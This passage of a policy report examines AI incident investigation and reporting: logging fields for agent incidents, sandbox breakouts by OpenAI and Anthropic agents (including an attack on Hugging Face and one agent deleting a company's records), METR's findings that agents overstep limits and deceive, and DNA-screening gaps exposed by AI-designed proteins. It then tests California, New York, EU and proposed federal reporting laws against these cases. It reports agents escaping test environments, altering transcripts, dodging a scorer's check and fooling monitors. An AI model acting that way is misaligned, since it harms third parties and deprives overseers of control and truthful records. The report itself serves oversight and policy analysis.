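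| Type of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, including written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, public documentation, and settings that aren't sensitive | Details of training, a log of changes between versions, and secure access to rerun the event |
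| Information about tools | Each tool's version, what it allows the agent to do, and what access it requires | What the agent did or tried to do with it, what came back, how it got access, and any errors |

To limit storage costs and protect privacy, the framework suggests keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer only if an investigation needs them or the agent is doing something risky. That initial period may need to be longer than six months, since Anthropic found the January incident more than six months after it happened. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs it covers for at least six months (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). A company that deleted its transcripts at that point would no longer have had the records needed to find the incident.

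With input from 23 experts, Pustozerova and colleagues propose 17 fields for reports about agents that an attacker has compromised. They say the same description of the agent could serve for incidents like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, where the agent itself did the attacking. The fields fall into these groups:

- the agent's course: messages with the user, written reasoning, the origin of its data, everything it read or changed, the autonomy its design allowed and the autonomy it actually had;
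- its capabilities: trust boundaries, the tools available, the tools it used, its actions on the operating system, the identity it acted under, the chain of people or agents who delegated the task, and its login tokens;
- its connections to other agents: the planned arrangement, the actual arrangement, the rules for coordinating them, and all messages between them.

The main additions to the earlier framework concern memory, delegation, and communication between agents. Records of who delegated what to whom would have been especially useful after the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents acted on one another's requests. For Anthropic's tests, it would have been important to report both the intended design and what happened in practice. Comparing the two would have shown that an agent designed to have no internet access used the internet for hours.

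More detailed reports also carry risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident just to make a company disclose its secrets, and that a compromised agent might tamper with the logs. They leave open how much of the logged evidence a company should include in its report.

### What pooled reports could have prevented

Pooling means that developers, contractors and government testers send their reports to one place, where somebody compares them. The dates suggest that sharing news can help uncover break-ins even without a common database or legal duty. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had publicly described what its own agents had done, and within three days it found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

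Earlier reports might have prevented later incidents, but this is conjecture. The best opportunity came in January, with the first of the four Anthropic incidents. All four happened in environments from the same contractor, Irregular, with an internet connection that should have been closed. If somebody had spotted the January break-in and told Irregular, a check of its other environments might have prevented the other three. Because neither company knew about the open connections until July, a duty to examine test transcripts might have led to a report sooner than a duty to report alone.

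Another chance came around late May, when OpenAI's staff noticed that agents in training had reached the internet without permission. A confidential alert to other developers could have led Anthropic to search two months earlier, and might have prevented the internal model's break-in if that happened in June. But Anthropic would have had to take a vague warning as seriously as it later took an attack on a well-known company.

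Anthropic's incidents and the cases at Meta and Google also involved the same contractor, Irregular. This makes a shared fault more likely but doesn't prove one. To check for one, somebody would have to compare Irregular's network records with transcripts from all three developers, and each developer normally sees only its own transcripts.

A check for open connections would not have prevented the other two cases in the table. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and the UK institute had switched the internet on. Anthropic's search on 24 July could have served as a warning to the institute about Mythos 5, but only if the institute's runs took place after that date.

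A pool would probably have been more useful for revealing a pattern in the tasks. Many of the exercises OpenAI's agents discussed were impossible. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its intended target, the internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise whose target it couldn't reach. Any one of these cases could look like bad luck, but together they suggest that an agent with an impossible task and no way to stop is dangerous in itself. One of Anthropic's experiments supports this. When researchers gave the internal model a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target.

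The closest thing to such a pool in early 2026 was METR's collection of 44 incidents, described in its *Progress Report* (2026). They came from public documents, such as developers' reports on new models, from private reports by the companies, and from cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how much it had done to hide this. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely overstepped limits or deceived people to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

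The collection is good evidence that such behaviour occurs at several companies, but it doesn't show how often, because the companies chose what to tell METR and nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. It also couldn't include incidents the companies had missed. For example, METR published it in May, three months before Anthropic discovered what Opus 4.6 had done in January.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

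By the time Anthropic disclosed the January incident, it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four cases. Anthropic found the January incident while preparing transcripts for the investigation. An outsider's request for complete records can thus reveal incidents that a company's own search missed.

The terms are much more generous than those OpenAI gave its outside investigators. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, while the investigators at OpenAI had six days. METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether METR can access training data or who can redact the final report. The restrictions that mattered most at OpenAI concerned these two points.

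METR has criticised Anthropic's safeguards before. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher worked inside the company, acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort.

In July Anthropic had also discussed letting METR run the models involved. METR could then repeat the experiments behind the revised explanation, such as restarting Mythos 5 partway through its attack. It could also examine Opus 4.6 as closely. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the Opus 4.6 case. It is most concerned about Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

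## Biological design tools: a gap in DNA screening found before any known harm

OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents that broke into other companies' systems, so they had transcripts for investigators to read. The developer of a biological design tool may have no such records, because many of these tools are open source and anyone can download a copy, run it and delete the results. In that case, a law requiring the developer to hand over its records would give investigators very little.

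But someone has to make a design in a laboratory before it can hurt anyone, and other people or companies usually take part. An investigator would depend mostly on the records they had kept.

| Stage | Who might have a record | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The user, on a private computer | Which tool the user ran and what it produced |
| DNA order | The company that made the DNA | The sequence, the customer and the date |
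| Laboratory work | The laboratory and its suppliers | Notebooks, purchases and leftover samples |
| Illness | Hospitals and public health laboratories | What made people ill, and where and when |

The first sign of misuse an outsider would notice is probably the DNA order. If the supplier misses it, the next visible event could be an outbreak. Catching the order is far better because nobody has fallen ill yet, but investigators can learn less from an order than from a transcript. The supplier knows the sequence and who ordered it, but not whether the customer used design software or which software it was, and it has only the customer's word for the purpose.

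### Testing the software that screens DNA orders

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, whose order determines which proteins a cell builds. Scientists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually send the sequence to a company that synthesises it. Most software for screening these orders compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if a sequence matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. His own company sells synthetic DNA.

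The weakness of this method is that proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes and do similar things. Design tools can find such alternatives, which is part of their value to medicine. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues tested whether the software would recognise a dangerous protein after an AI tool had redesigned it. They sent four DNA synthesis companies AI-generated alternatives to one known toxin, and virtually all the alternatives passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

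In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published a much larger study in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source design tools to generate more than 75,000 variants of proteins of concern, all on a computer, and checked whether suppliers' screening software flagged them. The four programs they tested differed widely, and the weakest missed most of the variants. After the researchers and the software's makers corrected the programs, they flagged on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work, but a small fraction still got through, as WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports.

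Nobody made any of these proteins in a laboratory. The researchers used computer predictions of each variant's structure to judge which ones might still work, but a protein with the right predicted shape may be harmless. The 97% figure is therefore the share of variants judged likely to work that the screening software flagged, not the share of real toxins it would stop. Measuring that share directly would mean making a large number of toxins.

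Another team avoided this problem by making redesigned versions of harmless proteins. Its results suggest that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the corrected software (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). This is reassuring, but harmless proteins may be a poor guide to toxins, and design tools keep improving.

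Wittmann and colleagues also gave the four corrected programs a harder test in 2026. Two did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. Each false alarm takes up staff time and delays a legitimate customer, which gives the supplier a reason to make its screening less strict. The researchers warned that a program good at catching ordinary threats may be worse at catching redesigned ones.

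All four programs check for similarity to something known, so they would miss a working protein unlike anything in their databases. Current design tools appear largely unable to produce such a protein. Researchers have begun developing software that would predict what a sequence does, or also check the customer's other orders, but none of it was ready for use in 2026.

### Telling the companies first

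Horvitz's first result was itself dangerous, because anyone who read it would learn that the screening had a gap. When he presented it at a workshop in October 2023, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised him not to circulate it (The Tech).

The researchers then followed a procedure from software security, in which a person who finds a flaw tells the companies that can repair it and gives them time to do so before publishing. Microsoft brought in screening-software makers, DNA suppliers and biosecurity specialists, and they deployed the corrections before the paper came out. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the project, describes this cooperation across sectors. Two years passed between the workshop and publication in *Science*.

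Even then, the researchers withheld the sensitive material. Scientists who want it must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that reviews who is asking and why. Restrictions are tighter for more hazardous material, and successful applicants must sign an agreement before they receive it. Wittmann and colleagues restricted access to the data from their 2026 paper in the same way.

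IBBIS can let qualified outsiders check the results without giving everyone instructions. The flattering ChatGPT update had no similar arrangement, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of how it had trained the model. But a committee decides who gets access through IBBIS, and a critic it turned away would have little information with which to check the results.

Several of the 2026 paper's authors also have a commercial interest, because they work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. In an NTSB investigation, the companies involved contribute their expertise, but the board's own staff write the report. The paper identifies the programs only by number, so a DNA supplier choosing software can't tell which program did badly. The companies might not have cooperated without these arrangements.

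### A test rather than an investigation

The *Science* study tested DNA screening before anyone, as far as we know, had placed a dangerous order. The gap it found was a weakness rather than an incident or a near miss, which are both events. The closest comparison in aviation would be an engineer who noticed on a map, before any helicopter had flown the Potomac route, that it ran too close to the runway.

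The work still had much in common with a good investigation. The researchers traced a failure to its cause, got the people responsible to repair it, and then tested the repair under harder conditions. They did not need an accident because they could test the defence directly. Screening software gives the same answer whether a customer or a researcher submits a sequence, and nobody has to make the protein. Researchers would find it much harder to imitate an aircraft's crew or a lonely ChatGPT user in a test.

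The relatively small number of companies involved also helped. A few makers of screening software could correct a weakness that affected many suppliers without changing the design tools. This is a big advantage when a tool can be downloaded, because its developer can't reliably recall existing copies.

However, a test can't reveal whether anyone had already used the gap. That requires checking real orders. A supplier that has kept its old orders could run them through the corrected software, much as Anthropic searched its old test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. An incident investigation would then be appropriate for any suspicious order. No supplier appears to have published the results of such a search, though one could have done it confidentially.

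It was also partly luck that anyone looked. Horvitz was preparing for a workshop, and no rule required Microsoft or the suppliers to try redesigned proteins on the software. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, thought the important thing was that researchers had recognised the problem early. They did recognise this gap early, but we cannot count the gaps that nobody has tested for.

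DNA screening has developed through demonstrations like this for more than 20 years. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus chemically, which showed that a supplier of synthetic DNA might help someone obtain a virus. Companies started to develop screening software a few years later. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the whole history as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. But they did not need an outbreak to react, because a published experiment can sometimes prompt action as an accident does, with far less harm.

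### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Investigators face a much harder job if the first visible event is an outbreak. In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to fall ill with anthrax, and at least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a military biological facility in the city, but Soviet experts were still defending the meat explanation to American scientists in 1988.

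The KGB had taken the hospital records. Two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. People who eat infected meat usually develop a different form of the disease. The pathologists and their colleagues published this evidence in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Yeltsin had said the year before that the military was responsible.

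An American and Russian team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then worked out where the victims had been by interviewing families and survivors and using a list of the dead that officials had drawn up for compensation. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility, and animals had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak.

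Their evidence that the anthrax came from the facility is very strong, but it doesn't show what went wrong inside. A former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme later wrote that workers had failed to replace a filter, but he was repeating what others had told him. An investigator in the NTSB's position would have asked who was supposed to check the filter and why nobody did, and would have needed the facility's records to find out.

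Such cases can take years even without obstruction. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI had full access to the evidence and still took until 2010 to close the case. It concluded that an Army scientist had sent the letters, but he had killed himself before prosecutors charged him. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. In July 2026 American lawmakers were still arguing about whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

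At Sverdlovsk, investigators only had to show where the bacteria came from. An investigator who suspected an AI design tool would also have to show that somebody had designed the organism or toxin, and that the designer had used a particular tool. An unfamiliar sequence might be evidence of design, but the investigator could hardly identify the tool without the designer's computer. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, thinks AI could also help with attribution. But it warns that AI could design agents that escape existing methods, and that investigators are not fully ready for the next attack, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

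As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly attributed an illness, an outbreak or a laboratory accident to a biological design tool. Probably no such incident has happened, since it would take so much laboratory work. But the lack of attributed cases is weak evidence of that, because an accident in a private laboratory could look like an ordinary infection, and investigators might never ask how the organism was designed.

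### Rules for DNA suppliers

For most of their history, American DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily, in what Gammack calls largely an honour system. Responsible companies pay for screening and may lose orders to competitors that skip it. The US government made screening a condition of its research funding in April 2024, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office. In May 2025 a new president ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules.

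The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out what it requires. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen every order above a very short minimum length, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
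- check who the customer is;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

These duties would help an investigator a great deal. The makers of verified screening software must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which could then start asking questions before the DNA arrived. A flagged order thus works much like a near-miss report. Eight years of records would also let suppliers recheck old orders whenever researchers find another gap.

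The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. A scientist who has one doesn't need to order DNA, so there would be no order record, which is the most useful record in the chain. A machine bought under the policy may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. NIST will also test software and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This would make the kind of test that Horvitz began on his own initiative part of an official's job, but only if Congress provides the money.

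But the policy covers only people and institutions that take federal research money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and someone planning an attack would have good reason to. The policy also won't take full effect until October 2027, four years after Horvitz's workshop. The screening companies corrected their software in less than half the time the policy will take, although the two were responses to different things and the policy covers much more.

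Only Congress can extend the duties to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all suppliers of synthetic genes (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)), and the House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills early in 2027 and have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. California's legislature has considered similar requirements, but Gammack argues that customers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

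The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind support a federal law and signed an open letter, published on 3 June 2026, that calls for mandatory screening (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). They also want suppliers to keep records that make orders traceable, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies give up little by asking for rules on DNA suppliers, and the letter doesn't propose any for the design tools. Gammack's support is perhaps more significant, since companies like his would bear the cost, though so would the competitors that now undercut them.

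Other countries are moving in the same direction. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, reviews initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

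Public reporting could also help an attacker. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say that by 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. The rest would be a serious weakness if attackers could look them up, so Monrad and colleagues also want "strategic ambiguity" about which suppliers might let an order through.

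A public database of missed orders would remove that ambiguity. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots is a better model here than the AI Incident Database, because an analyst can publish the lesson without naming the supplier. The drawback is that customers can't avoid a supplier whose failures they never hear about.

### Rules for laboratories and toolmakers

Reporting duties for laboratories are older. American laboratories that hold a pathogen or toxin on a federal list must report any theft, loss or release immediately and submit a full form within seven days. Institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health have 30 days to report significant accidents in research with engineered DNA, but must report the more serious exposures immediately. A private laboratory that takes no federal money and works with an unlisted organism may fall outside both rules.

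No equivalent of the NTSB investigates these accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps enforce the rules on listed pathogens, also runs laboratories. In 2014 it had to review how its own staff came to be at risk of exposure to live anthrax. Congress took accident investigation away from the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict of interest.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could have serious consequences for society. If a federally funded project unexpectedly turns into such research, the lead scientist must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours, even if no one has been hurt. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report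 it can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. The penalty covers failure to recognise the problem, so scientists can't avoid it by not looking. Agencies had until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance on how to apply the policy.

The policy applies if a scientist proposes to make a dangerous organism that a computer helped to design. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even work that designs new forms of biological agent, unless that work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The group can follow published tools and papers, but it won't see what people do with a tool after they download it.

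No federal rule in force in late 2026 appears to require the makers of biological design tools to report misuse or accidents. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training large models. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The order did not require developers to report what users later did with the models.

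A duty to report incidents would achieve little for tools that people download, because the maker would usually learn of an outbreak from the news. But if the maker had kept every version it released, with a description of the training data, an investigator could test whether any of them could produce the sequence found in the patients. The test could help rule the tool out, though it couldn't prove that anyone had used it.

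## Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union, tested on the same events

The makers of biological design tools have almost no duty to report incidents, but California, New York and the European Union now require the companies that train the largest general-purpose models to tell an authority about certain serious events. Most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 either fall outside these laws' definitions or are doubtful cases.

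### Who has to report, and by when

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first used a different definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that definition with one that copies California's almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

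The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines for meeting this requirement. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

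| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
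| EU, Article 73 | The national authority where the incident happened | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Postponed in practice to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In force since 2 August 2025 |

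Both states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The event must already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so imminent danger alone doesn't trigger the rule.

Article 73 has no practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems begin to apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law did not delay the duty for general-purpose models, but the Commission could not enforce that duty for its first year. Its powers to demand information or recall a model began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview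 of the Code of Practice* (2025), about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission has explained the Article 73 duty more fully than the duty for general-purpose models, even though the Article 73 duty has been postponed. Its draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident covers only Article 73, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. For general-purpose models, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). The law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that developers of these models use the Article 73 guidance as a reference point in the meantime (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

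California and New York require only a very short report, with the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to cover causes or evidence. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider also must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction would matter a great deal for a system that its developer can retrain within days.

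### What counts

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
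- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

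Only the last kind of incident on the list can happen without anyone suffering harm. If thieves copied a model's weights, its developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until somebody was hurt. Lawmakers narrowed an earlier provision on hacking so that it applied only when there was physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York's bill at the time covered incidents even if they only had the potential to cause serious harm, but its final version has the same limits as California's.

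The EU's definition of a serious incident sets a lower threshold for harm. One death is enough, and so is serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. The definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI system can have led to any of these indirectly. But as Sidhu and colleagues note, the harm must generally have happened, so near misses don't count.

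### Four events under each law

The table applies each law to four events from the earlier cases, assuming that the law was in force with its present wording and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were large enough to be covered. The break-in is the one in which Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records.

| Event | California and New York | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the code |
|---|---|---|---|
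| Flattering ChatGPT update | No: flattery is not one of the acts listed under "catastrophic risk", and OpenAI kept control of the model | Probably no: an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system | Doubtful: depends on whether it led to "serious harm to a person's health" |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Doubtful, though California said no: depends on the clause about deceiving the developer | No: the agents were not a high-risk system | Doubtful, though OpenAI notified the EU: the code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act excludes testing before release |
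| Break-in during a test by Opus 4.7 | Very probably no: nobody was injured, and there is no evidence that the model deceived Anthropic | No: the agent was not a high-risk system | Doubtful: the same clauses apply, and deleted records might be "serious harm to property" |
| DNA screening gap | No: the design tools are not frontier models, and nothing had happened | No: there was no serious incident | No: the tools are not general-purpose models |

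The result for the ChatGPT update would be the same if it had hurt many more people. Even if a flattering model contributed to hundreds of suicides, California's catastrophic risk clause wouldn't apply, because encouraging suicide isn't on its list of acts. The clause on loss of control would be hard to apply to a model that its developer could withdraw in a day. A death like the one alleged in the Raine family's lawsuit would probably be reportable under the EU's definition if the chatbot contributed to it, but not in California, where the boy lived.

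None of these laws applied yet in April 2025. California had not passed SB 53, and the EU's duty for general-purpose models began that August.

The Opus 4.7 case shows who has to report. California and New York put the duty on the developer, regardless of who runs the test. A contractor like Irregular has no duty to report, even if it learns of a break-in first. Members of the public can also report, so the victim of an attack could tell the state. But California's office must review developers' reports, while it "may" review the others.

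The laws are probably right to require nothing for the DNA screening gap, because the researchers told the makers of screening software directly. The federal policy on DNA suppliers fits that problem better.

### Why California and the EU differed over Hugging Face

On 10 August 2026, a California legislative committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

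The first three kinds of incident are easy to rule out, because the attack killed and injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception is harder to rule out, because OpenAI's agents had altered small parts of some transcripts and tried to get around a check they expected from the test's scorer. The law exempts deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exemption may not cover ExploitGym, which was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

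The attack would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it could be read either way. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company without human direction seems like some evidence of such a risk. But a lawyer for OpenAI could point out that copying four private code repositories is far less serious than killing 50 people, and that OpenAI saw no altered logs among those its monitors read.

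Snow also testified 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, which contain most of the evidence about deception. The state might have given the same answer afterwards, but it had much less information when it answered. SB 53 makes it likely that officials will again judge an event with limited information, because the developer first decides whether the event qualifies and has to give reasons only if it does. Officials may never see an argument for leaving an event out.

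OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The law may not have required it to. The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters had such attacks in mind, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. The Act also excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

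OpenAI had good reason to notify the EU even if it was unsure. The Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers and has said in its guidance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI had already disclosed the attack publicly, so a notification added little embarrassment.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

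### The clock starts at discovery

Even an event that clearly qualifies can go unreported for months, because the deadlines start when the company discovers it. In June, an AI system gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified in September.

California's 15-day reporting period would not have begun until August, so the first and probably longer part of the delay would have been lawful. The second part could have lasted from a day to two months, depending on the dates. New York's 72-hour period would also have begun only at discovery, but it would have allowed much less delay after that.

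Under New York's law, the reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. California's law refers only to "discovering" the incident. At OpenAI, staff traced agents' unauthorised activity on 27 June but didn't recognise how serious it was, and lawyers could argue about what the company had discovered that day.

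Reporting laws don't help if nobody looks for incidents. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, and only because METR had asked for complete records. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to search for events that fall short of that category. The EU's code expects signatories to look for serious incidents in outside sources as well, including media reports and incident databases. Those sources might reveal harm to users, but not an intrusion that the victim hasn't noticed.

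Journalists sometimes learn of incidents before regulators do. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September 2026 linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would set a much broader federal trigger, but with a large exception. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face attack. They cited the attack in their announcement, but it didn't prompt the bill. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026)).

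The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Such an incident could be any of the following:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
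- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of these require no harm, so the bill would make many near misses reportable. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test.

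The exception may be narrower than it looks. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents arguably left that environment when they reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which might still cover them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) listed this as an open question in late November.

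The bill also covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. The main model behind the attack was still unreleased, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out only in 2026, so neither earned anything in 2025. If "technology" means a particular model, the bill would not cover any new model until at least the year after its release. If it means a product such as ChatGPT, this problem does not arise. Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

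A testing exception is sensible because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a company that had to report it each time would have a reason to test less. But this justifies exempting only what happens inside the test. It doesn't justify exempting an agent that breaks into another company's servers, which harms the victim just as an attack by a released product would. California's exemption is narrower and better on this point, since it applies only to deception that the test was designed to produce.

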